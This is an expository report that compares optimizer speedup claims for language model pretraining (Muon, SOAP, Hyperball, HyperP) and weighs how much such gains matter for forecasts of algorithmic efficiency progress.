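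*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) also tested eleven methods, training about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best. Both scale each weight's update separately. AdEMAMix adds to AdamW a second, much slower average of past gradients, which in long runs reaches back about 10,000 steps. MARS reduces gradient noise by correcting for the change in the gradient since the previous step.

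Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used batches of at most about 100,000 tokens, while those by Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give methods that average out gradient noise an advantage over matrix-based methods.

This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than it fits MARS. In the smaller study's 124-million-parameter models, MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but ranked second at 262,000, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The 720-million-parameter runs also used batches of a million tokens, well within the range that Wen and colleagues tested.

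Tuning is a more likely cause for those runs. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, whereas Wen and colleagues found 0.004 to 0.008 best for a model of similar size. They also got better results by giving Muon's embeddings a separate learning rate.

The two studies also seem to disagree about long runs. Semenov and colleagues saw AdamW's gap in loss to SOAP and Muon shrink as training continued, while Wen and colleagues saw the speedup, measured as a ratio of tokens, grow. These findings can both be true because the loss curve flattens over time, so even a constant speedup produces a smaller and smaller difference in loss.

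In October 2026, Dang, Wen and Malladi tested the effect of batch size directly in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They trained a small GPT model on 1.7 billion tokens and retuned five optimizers at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 nats. At 2 million tokens it fell to third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. Under the refitted scaling law, these differences correspond to roughly 4 and 7 percent of the training tokens. Choosing the right matrix-based optimizer for the batch size can therefore matter almost as much as the remaining gain over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters.

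Dang and colleagues also studied why large batches raise the loss. They took a Muon run with batches of 128,000 tokens, raised the batch size 16-fold at various points and compared the loss with that of the unchanged run. In another version, they kept the small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. For most starting points, this removed 35 to 59.5 percent of the added loss over the next 134 million tokens. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the added loss by at most 3 percent. A large part of the short-term penalty thus comes from very few directions, which optimizer designers can target. The effect disappeared late in training, when the learning rate was falling.

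### Fixing the size of weights and updates

The most direct response to the shrinking speedup came from some of the same researchers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue that weight decay controls how fast a matrix changes, but only indirectly. Many matrices in a language model sit next to normalization layers, which cancel changes in overall scale. Doubling every entry of such a matrix barely changes the output, so the output depends mainly on the matrix's direction when its entries are treated as one long vector.

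An update u of fixed length turns a long vector by a smaller angle than a short one. If the updates are perpendicular to the weights W and unrelated to each other, each step adds η²‖u‖² to the squared length of W, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

‖W‖² = η‖u‖²/(2λ)

and the angle per step is then about

η‖u‖/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ)

With a learning rate η of 0.008 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, the angle is 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter eventually halves the angle, but the weights need many steps to reach the new balance.

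Their method, Hyperball, sets the angle directly. It can wrap around any optimizer:

1. Rescale the update to length R, the initial length of the weights.
2. Subtract η times this update from the weights.
3. Rescale the result to length R.

For example, if the weights are (3, 4), then R is 5. With an update pointing along (0, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the second step gives (3, 3.5), and the third gives (3.25, 3.80), which again has length 5. For small steps perpendicular to the weights, the angle of rotation is η, and weight decay is unnecessary.

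At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a token speedup over AdamW of 1.2 to 1.3, compared with about 1.1 for Muon with weight decay. The advantage grew as training data increased from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. Hyperball restores most of the speedup Muon had lost by that size, but the comparison covers only one model size, so it doesn't show whether Hyperball's speedup also shrinks as models grow.

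The researchers also trained one larger pair of models, with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens each. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats lower than AdamW's. By the scaling law, AdamW would need 1.7 times as many tokens to match that loss if the original constants are used, and 2.1 times as many with the refitted ones. Both estimates are well above the 1.2 to 1.3 times speedup measured at 1.2 billion parameters, which is a reason to suspect the baseline. The researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

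The longest runs used a 130-million-parameter model and up to 128 billion tokens. Curves fitted to the results put the loss after unlimited training at 3.065 with Hyperball and 3.079 with weight decay. If those limits were exact, Muon with weight decay could never reach a loss below 3.079, and Hyperball's token speedup would become infinite. Fixing the length of the weights barely changes what the network can represent, so a permanent gap would have to come from which weights training reaches. Hyperball had a lower loss over the tested range, but the data cannot establish that the gap is permanent.

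### A better direction or a better schedule

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, dispute where the gain comes from. Muon with Hyperball starts out slower than Muon with weight decay and overtakes it later. At a constant learning rate, the weights in the weight-decay version keep growing, so each step turns them by a smaller angle. Hyperball keeps that angle roughly constant. Larger steps often slow early progress but lead to a lower final loss.

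To test this, Xiao and colleagues recorded one optimizer's effective step size throughout a run, then adjusted the other optimizer's learning rate at every step to match it. Changing the learning rate alone reproduced part of Hyperball's slow start and later advantage. They also found that removing the part of each update that only lengthens the weights had little direct effect on the angle.

If Hyperball amounts to a better schedule, it is still useful because developers don't have to find that schedule themselves. But the gain would then come from better tuning, and a baseline with an equally good schedule would get part of it. The best optimizer to combine with Hyperball also depends on batch size. When Dang and colleagues tested it with each method, the best performer up to batches of a million tokens was KL-SOAP, a version of SOAP that estimates the correlations between gradients differently.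 At 2 million tokens, Shampoo again performed best.

### Claims of 1.6 and 2

Two related methods have larger reported savings. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which also keeps each weight matrix at a fixed length but adds learned factors that rescale its rows and columns and have their own learning rate. On large mixture-of-experts models, the method reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute.

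That figure is comparable to a token speedup of 2, which means the same model needs half the tokens and therefore half the compute. In smaller tests, with models of 181 million parameters and up, Hägele and colleagues searched for the best matrix learning rate for each method. This rules out the most basic kind of weak baseline, one with an untuned learning rate. But they kept the weight decay of the standard optimizers at 0.1.

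Keeping the length of the weights constant lowered the loss under both Adam and Muon, and the learned factors lowered it further. The method also needs no warmup, and removing warmup lowered the final loss considerably, so part of the gain comes from the learning rate schedule, as with Hyperball.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) introduces HyperP, a set of rules for choosing Hyperball's learning rate, and compares it with Muon instead of AdamW. At 6 × 10²¹ operations, about four times the compute of the largest runs in the eleven-optimizer benchmark, Muon needed 1.58 times as much compute as HyperP. The paper reports that this advantage grew steadily with scale and predicts still larger gains for leading models.

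The growth in HyperP's advantage may also come from how the learning rate is set. HyperP tunes the learning rate on a small model and lowers it for longer runs in proportion to T^(−0.32), where T is the number of training tokens. Going from 10.4 billion to 166.4 billion tokens reduces the rate by a factor of 2.4. The published rules for the Muon baseline adjust for model width and depth but not for run length. If the baseline's learning rate becomes less suitable as runs get longer, HyperP's advantage would grow even if the two optimizers were equally good.

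Researchers also disagree about how well Hyperball's learning rate transfers across depths. In the Hyperball paper, Wen and colleagues found that the best rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 between 4 and 512 layers. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* derives a rule that the best rate should fall with the square root of depth, or by a factor of 11 over that range. The derivation uses a worst-case bound, and the two papers use different architectures, so both results could hold in their own settings.

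| Method | Baseline | Speedup | Scale of the test | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | AdamW | 1.1 (tokens) | 1.2B parameters | Muon's settings predicted from smaller runs |
| Muon with Hyperball | AdamW | 1.2 to 1.3 (tokens) | 1.2B parameters | one model size |
| Magnitude and direction | AdamW | about 2 (compute) | large mixture-of-experts models | weight decay fixed in the smaller tests |
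| HyperP | Muon | 1.58 (compute) | 6 × 10²¹ operations | baseline may not adapt to run length |

Multiplying these figures would count the same gain several times, because three of the four methods control the length of the weights. None of them has had the kind of independent test that reduced Muon's claimed speedup from 2x to 1.1x.

### NVIDIA's runs with up to 72 billion parameters

Khona and colleagues ran the largest comparison, training two mixture-of-experts models with batches of at least 25 million tokens. One has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10²² operations, at most 1/200 of the number used to train a leading model.

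With batches of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower final loss than AdamW on the 30-billion-parameter model and had fewer spikes. This is evidence against reading the earlier trend to mean that Muon's advantage disappears at a few billion parameters. However, the model was trained on 1,000 tokens per active parameter, a range where Wen and colleagues would expect a larger speedup. They predicted a crossover for much shorter training.

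The results on benchmarks are mixed.

| Model and optimizer | Tokens per batch | MMLU-Pro | Coding | Math | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, AdamW | 25 million | 54.45 | 62.22 | 79.65 | 81.89 |
| 30B, Muon | 25 million | 58.19 | 62.23 | 82.52 | 82.38 |
| 30B, Muon | 50 million | 56.77 | 63.70 | 81.57 | 82.28 |
| 30B, Muon | 75 million | 55.61 | 61.89 | 81.47 | 82.61 |
| 72B, AdamW | 25 million | 57.52 | 58.97 | 84.04 | 82.66 |
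| 72B, Muon | 50 million | 59.60 | 63.48 | 80.79 | 83.31 |

On the larger model, Muon is 4.5 points ahead in coding and more than 3 points behind in math. Differences of this size are weak evidence that either optimizer is better, given how much scores varied between identical runs in the tests by Agrusa and colleagues.

More usefully, Muon worked with larger batches. The 30-billion-parameter model scored about as well with Muon and batches of 75 million tokens as it did with AdamW and batches of 25 million. At the larger batch size, a run on 3 trillion tokens takes roughly 40,000 steps instead of 120,000, which saves time for a developer with enough chips.

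A speedup is hard to derive from these experiments because Khona and colleagues did not tune each optimizer's learning rate separately. They scaled Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's, then used the same learning rate for both. For a weight matrix whose longer side has n entries, Muon's update UVᵀ has entries with a typical size of 1/√n. Multiplying the update by 0.2√n brings that size to 0.2, close to the typical size of an AdamW update before the learning rate is applied.

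Updates of equal size are not necessarily equally good, since optimizers in the eleven-optimizer benchmark had different best settings. Using a shared learning rate could therefore bias the comparison toward either optimizer. For example, if the rate suits AdamW better, the comparison understates Muon's advantage.

When Khona and colleagues changed the batch size, they used another untested rule, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and leaving the weight decay at 0.1. Dang and colleagues tried 216 such rules for Muon on a small language model. With batches of a million tokens or more, the square-root rule did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. The best rule overall kept the learning rate fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. The square-root rule may therefore partly explain AdamW's poor results with very large batches at NVIDIA.

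The 72-billion-parameter comparison also changes more than the optimizer. The Muon run's full batch size was twice AdamW's, and the run reached it gradually, starting at 2 million tokens and doubling at regular intervals. The researchers used this gradual increase only in their runs with larger batches, so the AdamW baseline did not have it. The small early batches gave Muon extra steps, which could explain part of its lower loss.

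SOAP had to be changed to work at this scale. Its standard implementation updates the eigenvectors only about every 10 steps and leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, this caused loss spikes that eventually subsided in a 621-million-parameter model, but training diverged at 8 billion parameters. Updating the eigenvectors at every step with the current gradient solved the problem. KL-SOAP then finished slightly ahead of Muon, and Khona and colleagues recommend it when memory is not the constraint.

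### From tokens to hours

A token speedup shortens training only if the optimizer's own work takes less time than it saves. For Muon, this work is easy to estimate. One round of the Newton-Schulz iteration on an n-by-n matrix takes three matrix multiplications, or 6n³ operations. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B operations. With k rounds, the extra arithmetic is therefore a fraction

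6n³k/(6n²B) = kn/B

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, five rounds add about 4 percent when each batch has half a million tokens. NVIDIA used 16 rounds, but they add less than 0.3 percent because each batch had 25 million tokens.

The added arithmetic is proportionally larger for mixture-of-experts models, because B is the number of tokens that reach a single expert. The 30-billion-parameter model uses 6 of 128 experts per token, so each expert receives about 1.2 million of the 25 million tokens. The 16 rounds then add about 2.3 percent to each expert's arithmetic.

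This overhead would rise to about 9 percent if the expert's ordinary multiplications ran four times as fast in 4-bit numbers while the Newton-Schulz rounds stayed in BF16. The savings from the optimizer and from 4-bit training therefore do not simply multiply.

Communication between chips is harder to estimate. AdamW updates each weight separately, so developers can split a matrix across chips however they like, but Muon and SOAP need the whole matrix. Each chip can gather a full copy and repeat the same calculation, which suits small layers, or the chips can divide the calculation and exchange intermediate results, which suits large ones. NVIDIA's software also assigns whole matrices to different chips for the update, then sends out the new weights while the next forward pass runs, which hides much of the delay.

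Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that brought the total overhead below 10 percent. A 10 percent overhead would cancel a token speedup of 1.1 and reduce one of 1.3 to 1.18. Whether Muon with weight decay saves any time at 1.2 billion parameters therefore depends on how well the software is written. Hyperball adds almost no overhead, since it only computes and adjusts matrix norms.

### A public contest on a small model

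An open contest offers another way to look for diminishing returns. In the optimization track of modded-nanoGPT, participants train the same small GPT model on the same data and try to reach a loss of about 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The Hyperball paper lists these results.

| Optimizer | Steps | Loss reached |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5,625 | 3.2790 |
| AdamW-type, with Hyperball | 4,875 | 3.2741 |
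| Muon | 3,325 | 3.2790 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 3,325 | 3.2782 |
| NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 3,250 | 3.2789 |
| NorMuon with Hyperball | 3,250 | 3.2778 |
| KL-SOAP with Hyperball | 3,125 | 3.2780 |

Switching from AdamW to Muon saves 2,300 steps. The best later combination saves only another 200, or 6 percent. On this task, most of the known gain came from the first matrix-based method, which fits the finding that the gains from such methods come from a single source.

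The first saving is probably too large. It implies a 1.7x speedup, more than Wen and colleagues found at any model size, and it compares a single AdamW run with a tuned Muon entry. The small later savings are also weak evidence about large models. Hyperball leaves Muon's step count unchanged here, but its advantage in the larger tests grew with training length, which a short contest on a small model would not show.

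### Who uses Muon

In their survey of published training recipes, Wen and colleagues cite models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta as examples of large training runs that had not adopted the new optimizers. They name one notable exception, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was trained with MuonClip, a version of Muon that guards against runaway growth in the attention layers. NVIDIA used AdamW for Nemotron 3 Super, although its researchers have since released software for running Muon and SOAP on large clusters.

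Kimi K2 is a leading open model trained with a relative of Muon, but its training does not show how much compute the optimizer saved. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their optimizers, so published recipes may not reflect how widely the leading laboratories use matrix-based methods.

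## Whether the remaining gains can support efficiency forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often summarize improvements in training methods as one number, the factor by which the compute needed for a given model performance falls each year. At a factor of 3, matching the performance of a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train this year would take a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. To sustain such a rate, developers need new savings every year, and better optimizers are one possible source. The share of the forecast savings that optimizers could supply depends on the rate, and published estimates of the rate differ more than tenfold.

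### Estimates of the yearly rate

In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year. But the estimated pace could change about tenfold depending on whether the performance target was easy or difficult, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022).

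For language models, much later work uses a factor of about 3 a year, which comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard texts. To these they fitted a version of the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues in which parameters and tokens become more valuable over time:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

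N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. For example, if a token became twice as valuable every year and a parameter every two years, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year.

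The exponentials in this formula have no upper limit, so a good fit to past models is not evidence that efficiency can keep growing. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving.

A higher factor, about 6 a year, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and assumed that

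capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, with a single training recipe for each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9.

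Each of the three Llama generations contributes only four models. The first two imply factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. Llama 3.1's k is only 0.12, so the formula attributes less of the observed improvement to compute and more to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay by Anson Ho, lists a still higher estimate by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used a simpler method, picking a level of capability and tracking the least compute any model had used to reach it. The median result was a factor of 16 a year, and Scher's best guess was 20, with a range of 2 to 200. Because so few models reach any given level, comparing a single pair can give an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly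 a fifth of the compute and came out about a month later, which would imply a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year.

Ho's best guess is now 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. This estimate covers all of training, including the stages after pretraining, and he warns that it might change from one day to the next. The essay also recalculates the interval for the 2024 estimate from updated data, widening it to 1.5 to 64. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the range of published estimates at 3 to 60.

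All these methods rely on past models that developers chose to train, which creates problems. The 2024 formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, the fit cannot cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate.

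Catching up with an existing model is also easier than building a better one. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual accounting leaves out the large model's training compute. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an older language model, using about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. A laboratory with the best model cannot save compute this way when training a better one. Catch-up rates such as Scher's are therefore a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to surpass the leading model falls.

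### How long a saving lasts

Suppose that optimizers and precision can each still halve the cost of training. This is generous, considering that measured token speedups at 1.2 billion parameters were 1.1 to 1.3 and that moving from FP8 to FP4 made the example run 1.26 times as fast. Together the two would make training four times as cheap. At a yearly growth factor g, a total saving F covers

T = ln F / ln g

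years of growth. For F = 4, that is 1.3 years at a factor of 3 and 0.8 years at a factor of 6.

| Total saving | 1.57 a year | 3 a year | 6 a year | 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.6 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 4 | 3.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |

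The lowest rate in the table comes from an experiment described below. Analysts often count precision gains as hardware progress, which leaves only the optimizer's factor of 2. Hardware progress has its own rate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts at a factor of about 1.3 a year in operations per dollar.

Even large errors in the assumed saving from optimizers and precision matter little, because the years of progress it can cover grow only with its logarithm. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, raising the assumed saving from a factor of 4 to a factor of 10 covers less than one additional year. Five years at that rate requires a 243-fold saving, so if optimizers and precision supply a factor of 4, other improvements would have to supply a factor of about 61. At a factor of 6 a year, they would have to supply a factor of about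 1,900.

If a forecast assumes a slower rate of efficiency gains, the same saving covers more months of the trend, but the forecast also predicts less progress. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to whether optimizer research is worthwhile. Halving the cost of a large training run saves a developer a great deal of money, even if it equals only seven months of the assumed trend.

### Savings that grow with compute

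If optimizers contribute so little, something else must have produced the 22,000-fold saving. To look for it, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues undid the improvements in a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

Most of the changes, including the choice of optimizer, improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the older LSTM network with a Transformer, predicts a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. If the two assumed halvings from optimizers and precision overlapped to the same degree, they would yield a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4. That would cover 10 months of growth at a factor of 3 a year, instead of 15 months.

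The picture changed when the researchers compared architectures at several sizes. After subtracting the unavoidable part of the loss, they found that the remainder fell as

- C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer
- C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

where C is training compute. The exponents look similar, but halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target loss falls. It was 7.9-fold at the easier of two targets and 29-fold at the harder one.

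Rebalancing model size and data also saves more compute at larger scale. Developers who followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues put most additional compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow as fast as model size. The two rules give similar results for small runs but diverge as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

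| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88 percent of the total. These numbers come from a revised version of the paper, which puts average growth at a factor of 2.1 a year, down from 2.23 in the earlier version.

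The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs have to be extended by about five orders of magnitude. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, varying the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the original estimate of 22,000, so the experiments do not show that the estimate was too high. LSTMs have also been tuned far less at scale than Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. In all of these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the saving.

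Better optimizers appear to give a one-time gain that doesn't increase as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in the scaling exponent between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Their models were tiny, and training with gradient descent was unstable, but the result agrees with earlier evidence that Adam's advantage is mostly a constant factor.

### What a steady rate leaves out

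Efficiency measured against an old method can grow quickly even when no one invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built the same way and trained with more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes 63 percent more efficient each year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it is always twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero, and a developer who already uses Transformers would not get the 63 percent annual gain.

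The example probably understates what mixture-of-experts models contribute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of their savings. One found 7-fold savings at 10²² operations and the other found 20-fold savings at 10²⁰, with savings growing with compute in both. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, the growth compared with ordinary Transformers is not zero. The general point about the choice of baseline still holds.

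Forethought also uses the earlier version of the Gundlach paper to separate the effect of time from the effect of growing compute. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the move to Transformers.

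This matters because growth in compute may slow. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected a slowdown by about 2029, as investment or chip factories reached their limits. It expected the effect on AI progress to follow perhaps two to three years later. Forecasts that treat compute and efficiency as independent would then be wrong about both. Gundlach and colleagues name two that assume smooth exponential efficiency gains regardless of compute: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, and GATE, an economic model of AI automation by Erdil and colleagues.

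In the more cautious of their scenarios in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tie efficiency gains to growth in training compute. They expect that compute can grow another 10,000-fold within a decade before running into limits such as the supply of power. By their figures, each past tenfold increase in compute came with a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency, so four more would bring a gain of about 835, which they round to 1,000. Over ten years, efficiency would then double every year, well below the threefold yearly gain they take as the current rate. A fourfold gain from optimizers and low precision would supply two of the ten doublings.

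MacAskill and Moorhouse's faster scenario assumes that efficiency grows by a factor of 8 a year, or a billion-fold in a decade. It depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more efficient. Progress speeds up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if the gain is smaller. They consider the two outcomes about equally likely.

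Ho points out that the estimates behind that judgment need correcting in both directions. They assume that efficiency triples each year, and a faster rate would mean that research effort has been more productive than they suggest. But they also count gains that came from applying a few old ideas to ever more compute as the result of research effort, which makes research look more productive than it was. After examining the evidence, Ho thinks the feedback loop is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

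Future progress need not slow just because efficiency gains depend on scale. Forethought argues that each increase in compute may make new methods available that were useless or went unnoticed at smaller scales. A method whose advantage grows with compute is also easier to notice in a large experiment, because even a poor implementation beats the old method. On this view, past gains are a weaker guide to the future rate of progress than either optimists or pessimists assume, since the methods available at 10²⁸ operations might be more or less valuable than those at 10²².

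### Savings from data, architecture and later training stages

Optimizers and number formats are only two of the ways to make training more efficient, and perhaps not the most important. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models' architectures and training algorithms are too similar to plausibly explain a gain that large, so something else would have to contribute.

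The most likely source of the remaining efficiency gains is better training text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, whose developers used large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, although Llama 2 probably knows more about things the benchmarks don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore comes from spending training compute on the skills that the benchmarks test.

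Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contributions of model recipes and training data separately. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes of optimizer, learning rate schedule and architecture. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

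| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Total saving | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24 |
| Training text | 12× | 1.51 |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57 |

Together, the two changes saved much less compute than the 44-fold reduction that multiplying their separate savings would give. Changes in training recipes improved efficiency by a factor of 1.24 a year, so they took more than three years to double it. An optimizer that halved the compute would match those years of progress, but its gain would still be small compared with the usual forecasts.

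These runs were very small, so they probably miss much of what model recipes contribute. Many recipe changes keep large runs stable or make long contexts practical, and they save no compute in a model that never had those problems. Small runs may instead overstate the gains from data filtering. A small model benefits from seeing only the best text, but a large one can learn from more text, and strict filtering would force it to repeat the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering disappeared with enough compute. Selecting text from the existing web can also save only a limited amount of compute, because the amount of text worth selecting does not grow as fast as forecasts require. Synthetic text could extend these savings, but Patel and Han did not test how far.

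The stages after pretraining have brought further gains. According to an estimate listed in Ho's essay, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cut the training compute needed for a given score on science and mathematics benchmarks roughly tenfold. They use much more compute to answer each question, so the saving partly moves compute from training to use. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from all post-training improvements together at threefold a year, without explaining how it reached that figure. There is too little public data on the compute used in these stages to check it.

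Ho notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year although training compute grew little, which favours this broader view over an explanation based only on scale. He thinks better data is the more likely cause. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute and scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Efficiency could thus keep growing for some time after the last useful optimizer is found, provided that these other sources of gains last.

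### Automated search

AI systems might find training improvements faster than people do. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that work on data looks especially suitable for automation. An automated researcher can filter a text collection in a hundred ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best version. The same procedure would work for optimizer settings or rounding recipes, where a small run gives a measurable result within hours.

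Improvements found in small training runs may shrink or disappear in large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The matrix-based optimizers, whose speedup shrank as models grew, are a mild example. A search that runs thousands of small tests would find many improvements of this kind. Identifying the ones that still work at large scale would require large runs, and the number of large runs depends on the supply of chips, not on the number of automated researchers.

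The reverse error may be more serious. If a method is worse than the standard one in small models but better in large ones, researchers who test only small models would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and their LSTM comparison shows how much of a method's advantage can be missed in small models. In their smallest runs, the Transformer's advantage was less than tenfold.

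### Comparison with human learning

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the strongest claim about how much room is left. They take an estimate by Ajeya Cotra that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations while learning, from birth to adulthood. They then assume that a future model, which they call GPT-6, will take 10²⁹ operations to train. If that model were only as capable as a person, human learning would be

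10²⁹ / 10²⁴ = 100,000

times as efficient. They expect the true limit to lie well beyond the brain. Brains cannot reuse the same connection strengths in many places, as artificial networks do. If the scaling laws carried over, the best use of a brain's size would also require about 10,000 times as much experience as one lifetime provides.

A 100,000-fold saving would cover more than ten years of threefold efficiency gains each year, or more than six years of sixfold gains. A factor of 4 from two existing methods looks trivial by comparison, and it would hardly matter if their gains ran out.

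The figure of 100,000 depends on the assumed training run. If a model reached human-level ability with 10²⁷ operations, the ratio would be 1,000, or about six years of gains at a factor of 3 per year. The estimate for the brain is also very rough. The comparison counts only from birth and leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain's learning ability, whereas a language model starts from random weights. Some of a person's apparent learning efficiency may come from inherited knowledge or structure.

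Even if this much improvement is possible, developers may not be able to achieve it with methods similar to today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating every doubling up to the limit as equally likely to be the last. On average, developers would then achieve half of the available doublings, for a total gain of about 316 times instead of 100,000 times. At a factor of 3 a year, the gains would last a little over five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that any feedback loop must level off eventually. The human comparison is therefore good evidence against a nearby limit on efficiency as a whole, but it doesn't show which method would supply the next saving, or when.

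### Why known methods always look nearly exhausted

A more general objection is that any list of known remaining methods looks short, because developers quickly adopt what works and nobody can list what has not been invented. A 2016 survey of ways to improve LSTMs would have found small remaining gains and missed the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017.

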